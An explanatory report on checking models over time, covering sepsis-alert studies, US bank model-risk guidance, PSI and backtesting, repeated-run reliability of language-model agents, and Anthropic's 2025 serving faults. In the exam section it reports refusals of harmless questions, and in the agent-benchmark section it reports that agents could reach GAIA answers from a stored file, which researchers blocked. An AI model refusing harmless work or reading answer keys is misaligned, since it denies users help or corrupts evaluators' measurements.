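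So version 1 may have helped patients at one hospital in the same year that it performed poorly at another. Tarabichi told Contagion, in *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, that the two studies addressed different questions, and that his was "Can a physician do better with the presence of a model?" A mediocre model can still speed up care if its alerts prompt a busy team to look again. The trial took place in an emergency department, where sepsis is easier to predict. Its alerts also brought in a pharmacist who could act on them, so the trial cannot separate the model's effect from the pharmacist's. The hospital ended the trial early because the results looked good, and trials stopped for this reason tend to overstate the benefit.

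Other evidence is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics sooner when hospitals used version 1. A before-and-after study by Cull and others found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began, but Dutta and colleagues warn that it identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff watching for sepsis record more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases falls even if no lives are saved. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis covering sepsis alerts of all kinds, found a 19% lower risk of death across 18 studies. That average combines many tools and ways of responding to them, so it does not isolate the effect of Epic's model.

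Neither of the large 2026 studies of version 2 measured its effect on patients. Wong and colleagues designed their study to measure accuracy, and they call for research on mortality. Dutta and colleagues kept the scores hidden from clinicians throughout. Version 2 is therefore better validated than version 1, but there is less evidence that its alerts help patients. A randomized trial like MetroHealth's, using version 2 in several hospitals, could provide that evidence.

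## Periodic validation of models in US banks

US banks use models to decide who gets a loan, flag suspicious payments and estimate future losses. Some are simple scorecards and others are machine learning systems. Since at least 2000, US regulators have published guidance on how banks should validate these models, whereas hospital researchers tested Epic's sepsis model largely on their own initiative.

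The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out a full routine for validating models in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers call it SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which is shorter and looser, so the 2011 text remains the more detailed account of how to validate a model.

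### The 2011 routine

Validation under SR 11-7 has three parts. The first is a check of conceptual soundness. Reviewers read the documentation, question the choice of variables and check whether the data used to build the model represent the bank's current customers. They also change the inputs slightly. If a small rise in an applicant's income makes the score jump, the model may be unstable.

Ongoing monitoring begins when the model goes live. Staff verify that the data feeds are still accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They also track overrides, in which an employee ignores or reverses the model's output. If overrides are frequent or regularly lead to better results than the model's output, the model probably needs revision.

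The third part, outcomes analysis, compares predictions with what actually happened. It needs the ground truth, so for loans it comes last.

People who neither built nor use a model, and who have no stake in the result, should generally validate it. The Federal Reserve and OCC called the aim "effective challenge" and said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Developers may run some of the tests themselves if an independent party reviews them critically. Users are a weaker check because they seldom object to errors that benefit them. Reviewers also need the authority to have a model restricted or changed, since the business unit could otherwise ignore their criticism.

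The reviewers are independent of the developers but work for the same bank and may use the same data, so their work is not necessarily external validation. The same principles apply to models bought from vendors. If a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank can still vary the inputs, compare the outputs with another model's and check the predictions against its own customers' outcomes.

### How often banks had to look

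SR 11-7 called for banks to review each model at least once a year, and more often if warranted, to determine whether it was working as intended and whether the existing tests were sufficient. The review could simply affirm earlier work, so full validation was not required every year. The guidance recommended full validation at "some fixed interval" but did not specify how long. It also called for validation whenever a model changed materially.

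In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models annually.

### What changed in April 2026

The agencies issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) on 17 April. The OCC published the same text with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026), and withdrew several older documents, including its 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

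Under the new risk-based approach, how closely a bank scrutinizes a model depends on how much harm the model could do. A model's inherent risk comes from its complexity, assumptions and data. Its materiality comes from its purpose and how heavily the bank's decisions depend on it. A complex model for a tiny portfolio may therefore need less scrutiny than a simple one that prices most of the bank's mortgages.

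| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review | Every model, at least annually | No set interval; timing depends on the model's purpose, method, changes and data |
| Full validation | Good practice at a fixed interval | No fixed interval |
| Use before validation | Possible if, for example, data are too scarce, with added controls | Possible for reasons such as urgent business need, with added controls |
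| Material changes | Validate before implementation | The frequency and scope of changes affect the timing of validation |
| Minor models | Less extensive work | May need only identification and monitoring |
| Reviewers | Generally no role in building or using the model, and no stake in the result | Objective experts with enough independence; rigour matters more than organizational structure |
| Banks | All those the two agencies supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with assets above $30 billion |

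The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted that the 2026 definition of a model is also narrower. It covers only "complex" quantitative methods and leaves out simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A smaller bank may still find the guidance relevant if it relies heavily on complex models.

The two texts differ less on independence than they appear to, because the 2011 guidance already judged it by "actions and outcomes" and not only by reporting lines. The change in status is clearer, since the agencies now state that the guidance contains no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices.

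### Generative AI and the promised request for information

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, such as a chatbot's answers to loan applicants' questions, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. The guidance still covers other machine learning models, such as a decision-tree model that scores loan applicants.

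In its April bulletin, the OCC promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including these two kinds. Regulators use such requests to gather evidence from banks and the public before deciding what to do. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

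Examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations by June, according to a Reuters report cited in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November the OCC announced a framework for its examiners in a bulletin called *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems and ties the strength of controls to the possible consequences of failure. In one of its examples, a simple rule-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

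The framework is not enforceable and sets no timetable to fill the gap in the April guidance. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adapt how often and how independently they check a system to how fast it changes, how much its answers vary and how much it depends on a vendor. Banks may monitor for rare, harmful events as well as average performance.

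### The dispute over looser guidance

Critics widely regarded the 2011 guidance as too prescriptive but unclear in key areas, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Reviewing every model each year also uses up scarce expertise. If a bank has 400 models but only enough reviewers to examine 100 properly in a year, an annual requirement encourages it to review all 400 superficially. The time since a model's last review is also a poor indicator of its risk. A new type of scam can make a fraud model obsolete within weeks, while a model for a stable mortgage portfolio may work well for years.

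The argument for a deadline is that it forces a review even when nothing seems wrong. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good economic times, which is when a bank has the least reason to question a profitable model. Without a deadline, reviewers can no longer answer a business unit's request for a delay by saying that supervisors expect a review every year. It is also harder for supervisors to prove that a practice is unsafe or unsound than to show that a bank missed a review.

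Some critics object more to the treatment of AI. American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, by themselves. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported in September that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Her request was about supervisory criticism in general, not model validation in particular.

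The flexible approach makes sense for minor models. It is harder to defend for a model used to decide thousands of loans, because an annual review costs little compared with the losses an undetected fault could cause. Large banks can still review such models annually. If they stop, they depend on monitoring to detect when a model needs a new validation.

### The population stability index

While banks wait to learn who defaults, they look at whether the people they score still resemble the people in the data used to build the model. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank divides the scores into bands and compares the share of people in each band then and now:

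PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a ÷ e)

Here e is the expected share, usually taken from the development data, a is the actual share today, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a bank set four bands so that each held 25% of applicants, and the shares are now 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%.

| Band | e | a | a − e | ln(a ÷ e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
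| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| 4 (safest) | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 | −0.511 | 0.051 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.133** |

No band can contribute a negative amount, because the difference and the logarithm have the same sign. Shifts in opposite directions therefore add up instead of cancelling. The order of the bands also doesn't affect PSI. If the extra applicants had gone into the safest band and the riskiest had shrunk to 15%, PSI would still be 0.133, so the bank has to look at the bands to see whether risk went up or down.

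By convention, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means a moderate shift that deserves investigation, and anything above 0.25 means a large shift that may require a new model. The example falls in the middle range. Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 contains these cut-offs, and they are not adjusted for sample size. If the population has not changed, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09 with ten bands and 100 new applicants, and about 0.001 with 10,000 applicants.

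PSI measures data drift in the scores and doesn't use data on who repaid, so it can rise while the model remains accurate, or stay at zero while accuracy collapses. Suppose the model predicts default rates of 10%, 6%, 3% and 1% in the four bands, and consider two possible years.

| | Predicted defaults | Year with new applicants: share | Actual defaults | Year with the same mix: share | Actual defaults |
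|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band 1 | 10% | 40% | 10% | 25% | 12% |
| Band 2 | 6% | 25% | 6% | 25% | 10% |
| Band 3 | 3% | 20% | 3% | 25% | 8% |
| Band 4 | 1% | 15% | 1% | 25% | 6% |
| All borrowers | | | 6.25% | | 9% |
| PSI | | 0.13 | | 0 | |

In the year with new applicants, more people default, but the model predicts the higher rate exactly. It is still perfectly calibrated, so rebuilding it would waste money, though the bank may still want to lend less or charge more. In the year with the same mix, the model predicts that 5% of borrowers will default, but 9% do. The bands also separate good borrowers from bad ones much less well, and the AUROC calculated from them falls to 0.58, from 0.70 when the model was built. PSI does not detect either problem because the mix has not changed.

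Changes in the inputs can also offset each other. If applicants' incomes and debts both rise, their scores may stay the same. Banks therefore often calculate the index for each input as well as for the final score.

### Backtesting

A bank can detect the failure in that second year only by checking outcomes. Backtesting compares a model's forecasts with what happened in a period whose data was not used to build the model. The observation period has to be as long as the forecast period, so a bank testing a 12-month prediction for loans made in January 2025 would follow them until January 2026.

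Suppose the model predicts that 3% of 10,000 loans will default, which is 300 loans. If the model were right and defaults were independent, the number would fall between about 267 and 333 in 95% of years. If 360 loans defaulted, the reviewers would need to investigate whether the model lacks an important factor, combines its factors wrongly or missed only by chance. Chance is a more likely explanation than this simple calculation suggests, because a recession hits many borrowers at once and makes the real range wider.

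Banks also backtest value-at-risk models, which estimate a trading loss that the bank should rarely exceed. At the 99% level, losses should exceed the estimate on two or three of 250 trading days. Three such days in one week are more worrying than three spread over the year, and SR 11-7 advised banks to check for clusters.

For models that make long-range forecasts, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended supplementing the full backtest with early-warning measures that start soon after a model goes live. One possible measure is the share of new borrowers who miss their first payment. These measures cannot replace the backtest, because many borrowers who default make their early payments on time.

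A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A model that wrongly rejects thousands of reliable applicants can therefore pass every backtest on the loans it approved. A few lenders collect the missing data by approving a small random sample of applicants they would normally refuse, and accept some extra defaults as a result.

### Running a rival model

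Banks also check a live model by scoring the same applicants with a second model. The industry calls the live model the champion and the second the challenger. The champion makes the decisions, while the bank only records the challenger's scores, much as version 1 of Epic's sepsis model kept running silently after version 2 took over.

Comparing a model with a second model is useful even before outcomes are known. If the two used to agree on 95% of applicants and now agree on 85%, something has changed, and the bank can examine the cases where they disagree. SR 11-7 called this benchmarking and suggested comparing against vendors' models or data from credit bureaus. However, a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and agreement is weak evidence that the models are right if both learned from the same data.

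SR 11-7 advised banks to compare the old and new versions' predictions with actual outcomes whenever they adjusted a model. If the new version does not outperform the old one, it probably needs more work before replacing it. The 2026 guidance still mentions benchmarking and backtesting but no longer describes this side-by-side test.

A comparison between the model in use (the champion) and a proposed replacement (the challenger) is fair only if both can be judged on the same applicants. But the bank used the champion to decide who received a loan, so it has no repayment records for applicants whom only the challenger would have approved. Some banks therefore use the challenger to decide a small random share of applications. This exposes real customers to an unproven model, and the bank must still give refused applicants an accurate explanation.

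### Credit models in the pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic broke the link between unemployment and missed payments, on which many loss models relied. After the 2008 financial crisis, US unemployment peaked at 10%, and the share of credit card debt at least 30 days overdue at commercial banks came close to 7%. A model built on data from those years would predict more missed payments when unemployment rises.

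Unemployment then jumped from 3.5% in February 2020 to 14.8% in April. Yet Federal Reserve statistics show that the overdue share of card debt fell from about 2.7% in early 2020 to about 1.6% in mid-2021, because government payments, higher unemployment benefits and permission to postpone loan payments kept many households solvent. A bank that checked only whether its mix of applicants had changed would not have detected this concept drift. The relief law of March 2020 also changed credit records. Lenders that let borrowers postpone payments generally had to keep reporting their accounts as current if they had been current before, so a credit file could show an account as current even though the borrower was paying nothing.

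The Bank of England surveyed UK banks that year for *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*. About 35% reported that the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models. The Bank attributed this to large movements in unemployment and postponed mortgage payments, which meant banks had to recalibrate both machine learning and traditional models. The survey recorded the banks' own judgements, so it does not measure the size of the errors.

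Recalibration usually keeps a model's ranking of borrowers and rescales its probabilities. If a model predicts twice as many defaults as occur in every risk band, the bank can halve the model's estimates. This is quick, but the correction is right only while the new conditions last. A model recalibrated to the unusually good repayments of 2021 and then left alone would have predicted too few defaults by late 2023, when overdue card debt had risen above its pre-pandemic level. A bank can instead add an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output, and remove it when conditions return to normal.

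## Language models asked the same question many times

Unlike a credit scorecard, which gives the same applicant the same score every time, a language model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong five minutes later, because it picks each word partly at random. Switching off that randomness does not fully solve the problem, since small rounding differences on busy servers can still change an answer. One run of a test is therefore only a sample. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a test in which an agent attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time, and a single run could not have shown which tasks it would pass every time.

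### All tries or at least one

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for customer-service agents, introduced the usual measure of success over repeated runs. This measure, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the chance that all k tries at a task succeed. An earlier measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds. It suits code generation, where automatic tests can pick out the one program that works. Pass^k suits customer service better because a customer who asks for a refund gets one try, and the next customer with the same request should get the same result.

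To estimate either measure, an evaluator runs a task n times and counts c successes. There are C(n,k) ways to pick k of the n tries, and C(c,k) of them contain only successes. Averaged over all tasks, the estimates are:

pass^k = C(c,k) ÷ C(n,k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) ÷ C(n,k)

With five successes in six tries and k = 4, pass^4 is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average. Pass@4 is 100% because any four of the six tries include at least three successes.

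Two systems with the same average can differ greatly on these measures. For example, system A might always solve the same 90% of tasks and always fail the rest, while system B solves every task nine times in ten.

| | One try | All of eight tries | At least one of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| System B | 90% | 43% | over 99.9% |

An ordinary accuracy score cannot distinguish systems A and B. The firm running system A needs to find the 10% of tasks the system cannot do and send them elsewhere. That won't work for system B, because the system can fail on any task.

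### An exam of easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in a minute or two. One question shows a neon sign with letters in different colours and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. Others involve counting objects, reordering text or following a simple formatting rule.

The Google team started with language models' elementary mistakes that people had posted on social media. It grouped the mistakes under 23 skills and wrote new questions for each skill. A question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise and startling for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four tries.

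For each question, the team wrote four close variants, for example with different names or a different picture, and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. This produced 315 families of five questions. Four people then tried the original question in each family with pen and paper. The team dropped 64 families in which fewer than three of the four people solved the question, and another 115 after an audit for ambiguity, wrong reference answers and similar faults. It then removed one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four questions across 20 skills.

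Each model answered every question six times without search or other tools, and another model graded the answers against the reference. For each question, Kelly and colleagues calculated pass^4, the estimated chance that four answers are all correct. They then multiplied the results for the four questions in each family to estimate the chance that all 16 answers would be correct.

| Model | One try | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
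|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models, shown in the first five rows, score an average of 97% on one try, 95.5% on four tries at the same question and 86% on a whole family. Repetition alone lowers their scores by little more than one point, and most of the drop comes from the variants. When one of the 12 best models failed somewhere in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four questions and got the other three right on all six tries. A correct answer to one version of a question is therefore weak evidence that the model will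 answer another version correctly.

Small differences between models on a single try also grow when the models are scored on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on whole families. About four of those 29.4 points come from refusals, which count as failures because the exam's questions are harmless.

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture, or miscounted objects. Another language model classified the causes of the errors, and a second one put the share due to visual perception at 72%. The share is high partly because 58% of the questions include an image. But the models also did worse on those questions. The nine best models scored 83% to 97% on text-only question families and 64% to 89% on families with images.

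### Whether the choice of questions exaggerates the problem

The exam's absolute figures make models look less reliable than they are, because every question was one that a model had failed at least once in four tries. Selecting questions this way favours those that models get right only some of the time. The team also cut one variant from each family, choosing the one that models found easiest unless the audit had flagged another. The 14% of families that the best models failed is therefore not an estimate of how often they fail on everyday questions.

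The objection is weaker against the comparison between models. None of the seven models used to select questions is among the 18, and 16 of the 18 came out after the selection ended. A chance slip during selection therefore cannot explain their errors, although some of their answers influenced the audit and the choice of variants to cut. Models from different companies also share the same weaknesses. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

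The exam also has no human score for consistency. The people who tested the final set of original questions were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the best models' accuracy on a single try. If their mistakes were random, they would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. The exam therefore shows that models fail on questions most people can answer, but it doesn't show that people are more consistent.

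### Agents that take many steps

An agent has more chances to fail because it acts many times in a single task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time and the agent never corrects a mistake, it completes 82% of its tasks. It completes eight tasks in a row only 20% of the time. Real agents catch some of their own errors, so firms have to measure task completion directly.

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a lamp or change a flight. The agent being tested has to follow the company's rules and update a database. An episode succeeds if the database ends up in the one correct state and the customer has received the necessary information. GPT-4o, the best agent in 2024, succeeded on about 61% of single tries at the retail tasks, but it succeeded eight times in a row less than 25% of the time. If every task had been equally hard, it would have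 succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. GPT-4o was therefore between systems A and B, nearly always solving some tasks and solving many others only occasionally.

Rabanser and colleagues, whose formulas for consistency and safety appeared earlier, turned this into a broader set of measurements. They divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Metrics |
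|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on every run; same mix of actions; same order of actions; similar time and cost |
| Robustness | Accuracy when tools fail; when data formats change; when the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration; higher confidence on tasks solved than on tasks failed; the Brier score, based on the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Share of tasks with no rule broken; severity of the violations that occur |

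They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and each model attempted every task five times. The tasks came from τ-bench and from GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many still did worse when the same request was reworded. On GAIA, newer models were no better at identifying which of their own answers were wrong.

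The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the consistency formula, which gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every time. On Princeton's online scoreboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80 for consistent outcomes. An agent that solves 50.3% scores 0.55, and the most accurate, which solves 80.0%, scores 0.85. An agent that improves from very poor to mediocre can therefore lose consistency points while becoming more useful. Pass^k avoids this problem because it counts only successes.

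An early version of the formula wrongly gave zero to every task whose outcome varied at all. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file stored with the tasks and from copies on the web, so it blocked access to both before the final tests.

### Newer results

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability follows automatically from capability only at near-perfect accuracy, which current agents have not reached on realistic tasks. Later tests suggest that capability improves reliability more than their results imply.

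*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) ran 19 models five times on 467 tasks that require a chain of dependent requests to other software. Depending on the model, 85.4% to 92.3% of tasks succeeded at least once, but only 42.2% to 86.1% succeeded on all five runs. For the leading models, the score on all five runs was only 1.8 to 3.8 points below the average score, while for one small model it was 26.3 points below. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) had a smaller and a larger model diagnose the causes of system failures three times each. The larger model raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 points, but it reduced the share solved on some runs and not others from 32–36% to 7–8%.

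Models still rarely succeed consistently on harder work. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 coding tasks written by engineers and chosen for difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, 67.3% and 63.7%, which include partial credit and do not differ significantly. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit on all five runs. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), an older model, Claude Opus 5, scored 96.5% when one success in three tries was enough and 77.1% when all three had to succeed.

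The model most likely to solve a task at least once is not always the most consistent. On *APIFlow-Bench*, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved the largest share of tasks at least once in five runs, 92.3%, but its score fell more than the leading models' scores when all five runs had to succeed. That 92.3% is relevant to a firm that can run a task several times and recognize a good result. If every run needs to be right, the share of tasks solved in all five runs is the better basis for comparing models.

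### What a deployer can do, and what it costs

The deployer first has to decide how much consistency the job needs. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful if it drafts replies for a clerk to approve, but not if it issues refunds on its own. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum scores before the test and keeping the metrics separate, so that a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another.

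**Retries** help only if failures are random and something can detect them. With a perfect checker and up to three tries per task, system B would succeed on 99.9% of tasks, using an average of 1.11 runs per task. System A would average 1.2 runs and still succeed on only 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra resembles system A in the Google exam. It succeeded on 97.8% of questions with one try, and at least one of four tries succeeded on 97.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest model, gained 15 points from the extra tries. Retries are also risky when an agent takes real actions, since a second attempt could issue a second refund.

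A firm can also pay for more reasoning before each answer. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on whole families rose from 74.3% at low effort to 92.4% at the highest, with about 15 times as much reasoning text. Gemini 4 Neon's score did not improve, even with over 12 times as much. Extra reasoning also improved results on text and arithmetic far more than on vision.

**Checks on outputs** cost less than human review, but they can accept bad work or reject good work, and a firm has to measure both error rates. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4, now an old model, judged 100 plans. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected 1 of the 55 valid ones. Of the 92 plans it accepted, 41% were invalid, compared with 45% before the check, so a firm would have paid for a second model call and gained little. Where one exists, a test that runs the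 code or inspects the database is usually better.

**Handing tasks to a person** is the most expensive option, and it depends on knowing which tasks to hand over. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests and gets 1,000 wrong, and people review the 2,000 requests with the lowest confidence scores, which include 800 of the failures. At $2.50 per request, the review costs $5,000, and 200 failures still reach customers. If the confidence scores were no better than chance, reviewers would catch only 200 failures for the same cost and miss 800. The quality of the scores therefore matters, and newer models have not become better at spotting their own errors on GAIA. Reviewers will also make some mistakes.

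Running all 115 τ-bench retail tasks eight times would have cost about $560 in 2024, at $0.38 per task for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated customer. But a firm that saves money by running each test only once can end up choosing the wrong model. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared a smaller and a larger model in the same three coding agents, with 52 runs of each combination. Although the larger model was better on average, a comparison based on one run of each would have favoured the smaller one 28% of the time.

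The same arithmetic applies after a repair. If an agent used to fail a task one time in ten, five successful runs are weak evidence that the repair worked, because the unrepaired agent would succeed five times in a row more than half the time. Ruling out the old failure rate at the usual 95% level takes 29 successful runs in a row. The firm should also spread those runs over reworded versions of the task, and repeat them when the provider changes the model behind the service.

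## A language model service whose quality fell unnoticed

Most firms that use a language model rent it from a provider, which can change the model, its settings or its servers without telling customers. In August 2025, faults began to lower the quality of the US company Anthropic's Claude models. The company's own tests missed the faults, and the longest-running one took about a month to fix. A 2023 dispute over OpenAI's GPT-4 had shown how hard it is to tell whether such a service has got worse.

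### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. One task was to say whether a number was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy on 500 numbers fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

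All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested both versions on 500 composite numbers. They chose numbers with no factor below 30 so that a model could not take shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", so the model's usual answer had changed, although neither version could do the task.

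Chen and colleagues then revised their test and added 500 composite numbers drawn at random.

| Test numbers | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% correct | 2.4% correct |
| 500 primes and 500 random composites | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
| 500 composites with no factor below 30 | Nearly all wrong | Nearly all right |

The second row still shows a fall of 33 points, partly because random composites are easier. More than half of those in the range used are even, and the March version could recognize even numbers. Anyone could repeat all three tests exactly, but they support different conclusions. The first measures only how often a model says "prime", the second also measures the ability to spot easy composites, and the third comes closest to testing whether the model looks for factors. A firm that had repeated the first test every month would have precisely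 measured a change in how often the model said "prime" and mistaken it for a loss of ability.

The two sides also interpreted the same answers differently. Asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March version listed the primes up to 139 and stated that none divides it. Chen and colleagues considered this correct reasoning, but Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the model had not done any of the divisions.

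Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished capability, which a model acquires in months of expensive pre-training, from behaviour, which developers regularly adjust through cheaper fine-tuning. They found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, but they warned that a change in behaviour can harm users just as much. For example, an instruction to think step by step raised the March version's accuracy on the primes and random composites from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version did not follow the instruction and scored 51% with or without it.

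The share of GPT-4's answers to programming problems that ran and passed the tests as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, they found that the share had risen from 52% to 70% over the same period. A programmer who copied the code by hand would therefore have seen an improvement, even though a firm that fed the output straight into another program would have seen many more failures. Firms need to test the output in the form in which they will use it.

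### Three faults in Claude in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and sells access through its own API, the interface that customers' software uses, and through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, traced the decline in quality to three faults in the systems that run the models, rather than to any change in the models themselves.

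| Fault | Period | Models | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | From 5 August; fix began on 4 September | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Out-of-place characters in answers | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| Most probable next word lost | 26 August to 12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | Not published |

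The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for an upcoming version of the service that could handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to those servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. The share of users affected was much higher than the share of messages misrouted because each person sends many messages. If 0.8% of messages are misrouted at random, someone who sends 100 has a 55% chance of having at least one misrouted.

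The routing was "sticky", meaning follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so some people had a long run of poor answers while others had none. The fault was much rarer on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. It occasionally made the model assign a high probability to words or characters that did not fit. A few people who asked questions in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the answers, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

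The third fault was the hardest to find. To write a word, a language model calculates a probability for each candidate, and separate software then picks one from the most probable. Parts of that software used different numerical precision and could rank different candidates first, so the most probable one was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable candidates sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. The engineers replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient.

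### Why users noticed first

Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after they became more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. In early September, the company's public status page still described the Sonnet 4 fault as affecting "a small percentage" of requests, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Anthropic published the figure of 16% for the worst hour in its postmortem. On 12 September, it added Opus 3 to the affected models in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

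Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the system by hand, and released it to a small group first. It gave several reasons why these checks missed the faults. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark score may hardly move. The evaluations were too noisy, and each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the faulty conversations.

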